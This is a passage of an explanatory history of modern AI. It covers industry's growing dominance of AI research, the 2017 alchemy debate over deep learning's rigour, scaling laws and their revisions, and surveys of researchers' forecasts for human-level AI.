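| 2017 | Momenta, a start-up, with the University of Oxford | 2.25% |

Corporate laboratories had won the first two ImageNet contests, so industry was already active in this research. The methods changed more abruptly than the winners' affiliations. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in 2012, but a year later the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks.

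A trained person makes errors on about 5% of the photographs, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organizers retired this part of the contest after 2017. The gains had become small by then, but only because an error rate cannot fall below zero, so the slowdown is little evidence of the limits of deep learning.

### Purchases and corporate laboratories

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a small company that the three AlexNet researchers had founded, and Hinton began splitting his time between Google and Toronto. Facebook hired Yann LeCun that December to run a new AI laboratory. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose software had learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) described companies recruiting professors and sometimes entire research groups to work on specific projects.

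In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh contrasts these laboratories with the older ones at IBM and Bell Labs, which supported basic research much as a university would. He says most leading technology companies now pay only for work directly connected to possible products. DeepMind fits that description poorly, since it spent years on the board game Go and on predicting protein shapes.

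Basic and applied research are also hard to separate in AI. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind large language models, and companies put it into products almost at once. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* uses this example to argue that AI is unlikely to settle into the usual arrangement, in which universities make discoveries and companies develop them. OpenAI, another example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit but created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computers and staff.

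### Measures of the shift

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI research in several ways. The table shows the figures Brookings published from their work.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
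| Largest AI models that companies made | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which companies led, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies increased their share of models and test results much more than their share of papers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that universities still produced most of the leading language and vision models around 2012. By 2022, industry teams produced 25 such models and university teams produced 2.

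Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) extends the series with a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. Companies working alone made 93 of the 102 models from 2025 (91%), universities working alone made two, and companies and universities made five together. Epoch AI chooses models by hand, looking for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations. Such a list favors the large systems that companies build and leaves out ideas, proofs and experiments that don't produce a model.

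Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went to industry, universities or government, the share entering industry fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Stanford HAI counts 280 entering industry in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who took university jobs rose from 79 to 145. These counts are small, so the share can swing sharply from year to year. It had already reached 66% in 2012, up from 48% the year before.

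Conference attendance shows how much the field grew. NeurIPS, formerly abbreviated NIPS, went from about 600 attendees in 1987 to about 26,400 in 2025, including online participants. The 16 AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees in total, counting people once for each conference they attended.

The number of papers has also grown, but it has become a less reliable guide to the amount of research. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year for the first eight years and about 40% a year for the next two. These totals cover all subjects, including physics and mathematics. Submissions in the server's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, as 闻乐 (2026) reported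 for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, while the other categories roughly doubled.

AI tools explain part of the increase, because they make papers quicker to produce. On October 1, 2026, the server limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while staff developed better rules and improved their screening tools. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented a larger rise, but it cannot stop more people from submitting one or two papers each.

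### Why companies took the lead

Computing power is probably the main reason machine learning moved into industry. In 2021 companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities', and larger models need more computing to train. Canada's national research computing service saw academic demand for graphics chips grow 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years it could meet only 20% of that demand. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. A proposed American program to give researchers computers and data would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which would pay for about four training runs at GPT-4's reported cost if spent on nothing else.

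Companies also have data that universities cannot get, such as records of what people search for, buy and watch. Brookings cites the messages WhatsApp users sent in 2020, about 100 billion a day, but this is a weaker example because encryption prevents the company from reading them. Private data cannot fully explain machine learning's move into industry, since ImageNet was public and developers trained the early large language models mostly on text from the open Web.

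Products give companies another advantage. When millions of people use a translation or search service, their corrections and clicks show engineers where it fails, which can help them improve the next version. The service's revenue also pays for more computers. A university project usually ends with a paper, and the group learns much less about how its method performs in daily use.

High pay helped companies recruit, but *The Future of Computing Research* also mentions students' belief that they could have a large, immediate effect in industry and lead a less complicated life there. A modest number of professors left too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 42 AI faculty members who moved from North American universities to industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. These counts understate the effect, because a department that loses a well-known professor may also lose the students that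 person would have trained.

### What universities lost and what they still do

Most university groups can no longer build a model that competes with the best. Thompson told MIT Sloan that people might worry that academics would "get priced out", and that the research found this was already happening. Universities have also lost some of their ability to check other people's work, because outside researchers can test a model's answers but cannot repeat its training if the developer withholds the details. Developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most powerful models.

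Some scholars also worry about how companies influence which topics get studied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies finding that AI research, especially research involving companies, increasingly concentrates on a few tasks and methods. Companies are unlikely to be the only cause. University teams in the ImageNet contest switched to convolutional networks within a year because these networks won, and any method that works this well will draw people away from the alternatives.

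Universities still wrote 68% of AI papers with known affiliations in 2024, compared with 11% for companies. They also wrote most of the 100 most-cited papers, while the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. That drop may only mean that companies now publish less of their best work.

Academic researchers also examine commercial systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition systems had racial and gender biases. Model size also matters less in some sciences than it does for chatbots. Stanford HAI reports that a protein model with 111 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat earlier leading methods on a standard test. Most general-purpose models for scientific work come from collaborations between sectors.

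### The return of the name "AI"

Researchers who had spent years calling their work "machine learning" or "deep learning" began to call it AI again as it succeeded. Technology companies usually give old ideas new names to make them sound exciting, but Haigh points out that this time they gave new technology an old name with a record of disappointment. He thinks the reason is cultural, since "machine learning" sounds technical, while everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films.

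He argues that the name makes predictions of AGI seem more plausible, whereas a warning that "large language models will kill us all" would lead people to ask how. The name also, he says, leads customers to expect the precise, logical computers of science fiction. The lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, then asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions and received fabricated ones.

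The name may matter less than Haigh suggests. He also describes how people in the 1960s readily credited Eliza, a very simple conversation program, with understanding. Fluent conversation seems to create that impression whatever the program is called. A more ordinary explanation for the change of name is that "AI" was an odd label for a spam filter but suits a single program that can translate, write code and answer questions about law.

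The name "artificial intelligence" makes it harder to discuss how mature the technology is. It covers both the goal of the 1956 workshop and the products that companies sell now, so people can easily take a product's success as progress toward that goal.

### Prizes and commercial success as evidence of maturity

The field's scientific standing rose along with its commercial value. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks, done in the 1980s when they had little commercial use. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of that year's chemistry prize for predicting protein structures at DeepMind, a company laboratory.

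However, prizes are weak evidence that a technology will last. Edward Feigenbaum shared the 1994 Turing Award after the market for expert systems had collapsed. Company hiring is also ambiguous evidence, since firms rushed to set up AI groups in the 1980s too. The stronger evidence is that Google, Facebook and Microsoft found uses for neural networks across their existing products, which few companies had managed with expert systems.

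Judged by how widely it was used, machine learning was mature inside the largest technology companies well before most other organizations had adopted it. Those companies' spending on research shows that they expected current methods to keep improving, though investors in expert systems had expected the same. Neither the hiring nor the sales measures how close AI is to human-level ability or how well anyone understands why it works.

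## 2017–2026: whether deep learning is a mature science

By 2017 neural networks were a commercial success, but researchers were arguing in public about how little anyone understood them.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS for an older paper on kernel methods, which include support vector machines. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, a word Dreyfus had applied to AI in 1965. Alchemists made real discoveries in metalworking and glassmaking, he said, but they also tried to turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems used in health care.

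His examples were everyday tools. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, worked extremely well, but nobody understood why. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, could reach very different solutions if the computer added the same numbers in a different order. He also cited an engineer's training run that had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary bug. The change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

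They also said they wanted better experiments more than theorems. Too much research, they wrote, consisted of beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". One odd result of this habit, they wrote, is that a training method that reduces error on the training examples faster can produce a network that does worse on new ones. They attributed this to researchers having adjusted the design of their networks until the usual training methods worked, so that changing either the design or the training method could make the other work less well.

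In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists study simple things until a complicated one becomes useful. He added that insisting on theory had already harmed the field by leading it to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favor of methods with mathematical guarantees. The history partly supports him, although neural networks in those years also lacked data and computing power.

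The two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that "math for math's sake won't help" and said the problem was one of teaching, because what newcomers saw looked like magic. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares deep learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a theory, a comparison that suits Rahimi's case better than the steam engine does. A cipher may work for years and become worthless when an opponent finds its flaw, so past success is little evidence that it will withstand attacks nobody has tried yet.

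### Jordan's bridges

In a 2018 essay, "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", Michael Jordan, also at Berkeley, argued more broadly that AI was at a stage like bridge-building before civil engineering, when some bridges fell down in ways their builders had not foreseen. He thought AI had useful components but no principles for combining them. He was concerned with "societal-scale" systems that involve machines, people and their surroundings, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *We call them "AI", but that confuses and distracts us*.

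Jordan's example was a prenatal scan. A doctor saw white spots near the heart of Jordan's unborn child and put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the rule linking the spots to Down syndrome came from a British study done about ten years earlier on a machine with lower resolution. The newer scanner was probably showing spots that the old one could not detect, and the doctor recalled that diagnoses had risen when the newer one arrived. The scanner worked and the study may have been sound, but the study's results could not be relied on to interpret the newer scanner's images. Valiant's guarantee for machine learning fails in a similar way when a system is used on data that differ from the kind it was trained on.

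Wladawsky-Berger (2018), who discussed the essay that August, noted that Gartner had recently put machine learning and deep learning at the top of its hype cycle. Jordan's argument would hold even without the hype, because the better a component works, the more large systems people will build from it.

### Scaling laws

The strongest evidence that deep learning is predictable came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better predictions. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters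 N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

For the largest model in the study, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right token. Ten times as many parameters would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, lowering it to 1.93 and raising the typical probability to about 14%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

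The regularity held over six orders of magnitude in model size, and the network's shape hardly affected it. But Kaplan and his colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws. They compared their results to the gas laws, which chemists knew before anyone could derive them from the motion of molecules. They showed that their equations would contradict each other at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the trends had to break by that size.

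### The 2022 revision

Kaplan's team recommended using extra computing power mostly to train bigger models. They found that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, the developers of several of the largest models followed this approach, training each on about 300 billion tokens regardless of its size.

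Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when computing power grows tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher.

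| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | About 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, being smaller, was cheaper to run. Hoffmann's team traced much of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and normally shrinks toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model and taken readings partway through, before the rate had fallen, which made short training runs look worse than they were. This routine experimental choice helped make some of the world's most expensive models too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and no theory existed that could have exposed the mistake.

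Researchers have since corrected the 2022 work too. Its formula,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

adds a floor E to one term for parameters and another for the amount of data D. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original measurements and found that the published margins of error were too narrow. The data exponent β was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the refit. With the first value, ten times the data removes 48% of the data term, and with the second it removes 57%.

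Developers have also moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. They now often train small models on far more text than it implies, because small models are cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Skaling* (2026) found that the 2022 formula is off by several percent when model size and data are most out of balance, so it is least accurate for the small models trained on the most text for their size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" and warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

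### Rival explanations of the power law

Most explanations of scaling laws start from the data. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones, and the same may be true of facts and skills. If a model learns the common things first, each increase in scale adds something rarer and less useful. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes this as a popular suggestion but questions how well the theoretical work represents real language. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived exact laws for a toy model that predicts each token from only the previous one. They say that explanations from first principles "remain limited even in simple settings".

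Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closer to practice by predicting the exponent for data from two properties of text:

1. With P tokens of training text, chance alone produces apparent links between tokens of a size proportional to P^(−1/2).
2. Real links between tokens n places apart weaken as n^(−β), where β is a property of the text and not the exponent in Hoffmann's formula.
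3. A model can learn only the links that stand out from chance, so the length of context it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. Knowing the previous n tokens leaves some avoidable uncertainty about the next one, which shrinks as n^(−γ).
5. The avoidable part of the loss therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of short children's stories, γ was 0.325. If β were 1, a value made up for illustration, a hundred times as much text would let a model use ten times as much context and would cut the avoidable loss by about 53%. The predictions matched the results of small models trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, the team had to train models to estimate γ, because there are too many possible contexts to count, so the predictions did not come from the raw text alone.

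In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent for data is close to one third regardless of the text. They attribute this to softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and think the data affects only the coefficients. They cite 0.28 and 0.37 as evidence because both are near a third, but a range that wide would fit many theories. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found that some of the components that select earlier tokens show the growth pattern this mechanism predicts, but did not find it in the output layer.

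The disagreement matters for planning training runs. If Liu and Gore are right, the number of training steps is the main limit, so developers who run short of new text could make progress by reusing what they have. According to Cagnetta's team, more text helps because it makes real links distinguishable from coincidences, which repeating the same text cannot do.

### Rigor and the reliability of tests

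Researchers could predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to the more encouraging result that loss does track ability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. This result is more useful to researchers who run controlled comparisons than to a company that changes its data with each new model.

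Research papers have also presented guesses as explanations. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, discusses batch normalization, one of Rahimi's examples. Its inventors speculated about why it worked, and later papers repeated the speculation as fact. Steinhardt admitted to doing something similar in a 2017 paper, which attributed a weakness to the large number of features in the data without an experiment to measure their effect.

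Hutson pointed out in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Science, 2018) that irreproducible results are a separate problem, since researchers may be able to repeat a result exactly and still not know what causes it. One common source of false results is data leakage, in which information from the test cases slips into training. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reported that earlier reviews had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models no longer outperformed decades-old statistical methods. Most of these papers applied machine learning to other sciences, so they are better evidence that users easily make mistakes than that deep learning itself is flawed.

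In 2019 Recht and three colleagues ran the kind of controlled experiment he had asked for. They collected new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, so the original scores had been too high to predict how well they would do on slightly different pictures. But the models that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, which suggests the contest had ranked the methods reliably.

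### Theory and interpretability in 2026

The fullest recent assessment is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), in which fourteen theorists argue that a theory is on its way. They also write that understanding "remains primitive" and that work on large models is still "more alchemy than science", admissions that are more credible coming from optimists. They are optimistic partly because networks are easy to study. Researchers can record every weight at every step and rerun the experiment, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information.

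Theorists have made progress on gradient descent since Rahimi complained about it. Suppose the error near its lowest point is ½λx², where x is the distance from that point and λ is the curvature. With learning rate η, each step replaces x with (1 − ηλ)x, which shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20. A curvature of 15 multiplies x by −0.5 at each step, so training converges, while a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so training should diverge. In experiments, the curvature of real networks climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can now explain why. As x flips sign from step to step, the oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions. But the full explanation covers only training that uses all the data at every step, and developers of large models use small batches and more elaborate methods.

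Other theoretical work already saves money by letting engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, but a set of rules derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks keeps it nearly constant. Simon and his colleagues note that the theory does not fully explain why the rules work so well at practical sizes.

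Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have found many recognizable mechanisms in large networks. They look for features, internal signals that stand for something such as a concept, and for circuits that combine them. Simon's team considers the field "largely a qualitative science" that depends heavily on human judgment. It has no agreed definition of a feature, and it relies on assumptions that may not always hold, such as that each mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network. Researchers can therefore sometimes show that a model contains a certain mechanism, but they have no general way to show that it contains no others.

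### How far the steam engine comparison holds

LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Even after Carnot's work of 1824, thermodynamics was not firmly established until after 1850, according to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes engineers' gradual improvements and the new science as separate developments that came together only in the 1850s. People have likewise used neural networks despite weak theory. But the contrast between engineering and science is less sharp than LeCun suggested, since James Watt, who did much to improve the steam engine, also studied heat as a question of chemistry.

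Thermodynamics eventually let engineers calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, which they could not find by trial and error. In modern form, that maximum is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150 °C and releases heat at 40 °C can turn at most 26% of the heat into work, whatever its design. Deep learning has no equivalent limit. The floor E in the 2022 formula comes from fitting a curve to past models and covers only the prediction of text, so nobody can calculate how much current methods can still improve.

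Weak theory also makes it harder to give assurances about AI than about an engine. A builder could test a boiler above its working pressure and add a margin of safety, because the boiler would face only a few kinds of strain. People give a general-purpose language model requests that no tester tried, and without a theory, testers can't reason soundly from the cases they tried to the rest.

LeCun's list also includes only inventions that succeeded. The alchemists had practical successes too, and they couldn't have known that their furnaces would never make gold. Good results from a poorly understood method are evidence that it will keep working on similar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can reach a distant goal such as human-level AI.

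## 2005–2026: what surveys of AI researchers say about the distance to human-level AI

No theory can predict when human-level AI will arrive, so people who want a date usually poll researchers. Such polls became common only after 2005, more than thirty years after the 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists. The predicted dates have generally moved closer since then, but they vary so much with the wording of the question and the choice of respondents that no single year represents the field's opinion.

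### Small polls from 2005 to 2013

The first polls reached small, unusual groups. In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to American reports on emerging technologies when people could build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes a vote there on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

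People who worked on AGI were far more optimistic. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll at a 2009 AGI conference, where 21 participants gave their best guesses of when AI would reach several milestones if funding stayed the same. In 2011 the writer James Barrat and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel e-mailed two questions to people who had attended that year's conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018), nearly half of the 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. At Dartmouth only 19% had expected success within fifty years. The Dartmouth question was stricter, but the difference was probably due mainly to the audience, since few people who think AGI is impossible go to a conference on it.

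In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They called this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that later surveys used for a much higher standard.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
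| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 is earlier than the medians of three of the four groups. Participants in the AGI conferences were the most willing to answer, so they supplied 42% of the replies and moved the overall median towards their own. The most-cited authors were a better guide to mainstream opinion, but the sample included only 29 of them.

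### Surveys of published authors, 2016–2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and several co-authors then surveyed a broader sample. In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two further rounds. The 2022 round went to a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, offered each participant $50, and got 2,778 responses.

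All three rounds included one question about HLMI, which covers every task, and one about full automation of labor, the point when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the team told respondents to consider what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

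| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the chance of HLMI by every future year, and then averaged the curves. With this method, a minority who expect HLMI early visibly raise the average for the near future. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI reached 10% by 2027. The average would also have been 10% if a fifth of respondents had given a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else had given none, even though no respondent would have given 10%. Individual answers varied widely. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise but did not mean that researchers agreed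 more.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this cannot explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers that year as everyone else.

But researchers' expectations for specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The 50% dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for human-level AI, and 11 of the 32 moved later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how fast the field was moving more than their estimates for particular tasks.

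The study's answers date from October 2023, although the journal version appeared in October 2025. No later round appears to have been published.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace's team tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting respondents in half. One half gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats can express the same forecast, so someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. Yet in 2023 the first half put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away, and the second half put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

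Because respondents were assigned at random, the two halves should have held similar views, so the form of the question must have caused most of this difference. One possible reason is that people start from the figures they are given. Someone asked to name a year for a small chance may think of a near date and work outward from it, while someone shown a list ending at 40 years may take it as a hint that progress will take decades.

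The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, at 69 years, and harder to defend. The two dates should nearly agree, for the following reasons:

1. An occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations, cuts and stitches.
2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation.
3. Deciding which task to do next, and fitting the tasks together, are also tasks, so no part of the occupation is left over.
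4. Full automation should therefore be feasible as soon as HLMI is, or very soon afterwards.
5. The chance of full automation by any given year should be about as high as the chance of HLMI, and the 50% date should be about the same.

In all three surveys, the answers put full automation of occupations at least 69 years after machines outdo people at every task. If anything, full automation could come first, since people also do tasks that belong to no occupation. Taken together, the answers imply a substantial chance that machines will outdo people at every task decades before they can do every occupation.

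The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people who feared a war or a collapse might have given later dates for full automation. This would account for much of the gap only if they thought such a disaster fairly likely. Before the question about full automation, respondents also estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This probably brought to mind hard cases that the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question did not. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

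Most respondents probably did not have a date in mind and produced one when asked. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and the median participant finished the survey in about 16 minutes. Changes in the answers to the same question over time are therefore better evidence than the dates themselves. The dates for HLMI and full automation both moved much closer between 2022 and 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year closer while the full automation date moved 28 years further away, so the surveys do not show clearly whether researchers became more optimistic in that period.

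The team also estimated a date indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone joined ten years ago and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this projection is for single areas of AI, and reaching human-level ability in all of them would take as long as the slowest area takes.

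### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 meeting included the panel on a coming "AI winter", surveyed its members and others in its community for a report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025), of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. AAAI's description of the survey gives no response rate.

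The survey's best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* kept the broad wording, while Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed it to scaling up large language models. The narrower claim more or less follows from the broader one, since anyone who doubts that today's approaches together are enough should also doubt that one of them is. But it leaves out the stronger finding that respondents also doubted the existing alternatives. Some respondents, though, may have taken "current approaches" to mean language models.

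Neither version gives a date. A researcher could think scaling is not enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within ten years. "Current" also meant methods in use around the end of 2024, so a later system that reached AGI by a new method would not prove these respondents wrong.

Both outlets gave the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but people chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, so the true base was probably smaller. The effect of this choice is clearer in the survey's other famous figure, the 79% who saw a mismatch between perception and reality. In the chapter with that result, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks notes that only 36% of respondents answered its questions and warns that they were self-selected. That is about 171 people. About 135 of them saw a mismatch, or 28% of everyone who took the survey.

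The statement they rejected was "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development." It doesn't specify whose perception is meant, and a respondent could reject it either for thinking that people overestimate AI or for thinking that they underestimate it. Most respondents probably thought people overestimate AI, since 74% also agreed that hype was driving the direction of research. But Henry Kautz, who led another chapter of the report, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags the technology by a year or two.

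Among respondents who answered questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which suggests they saw symbolic techniques as part of what AI still lacked. AAAI has long been a venue for symbolic AI, so a survey of authors at machine learning conferences might well have found less support for these techniques.

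### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys the same people every month, whereas the surveys described so far asked a new set of people each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first full report on these monthly surveys, covered 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. The institute also puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

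Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, which included a question on AGI. The definition required a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
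- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is demanding because the system has to succeed in every such occupation. A system would not qualify if it surpassed nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants but fell short of good psychotherapists, or if it were only as good as an average professional.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median year of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) rather than 50%, because the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The figure is only approximate, since multiplying the medians of a group's answers is not strictly valid.

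| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

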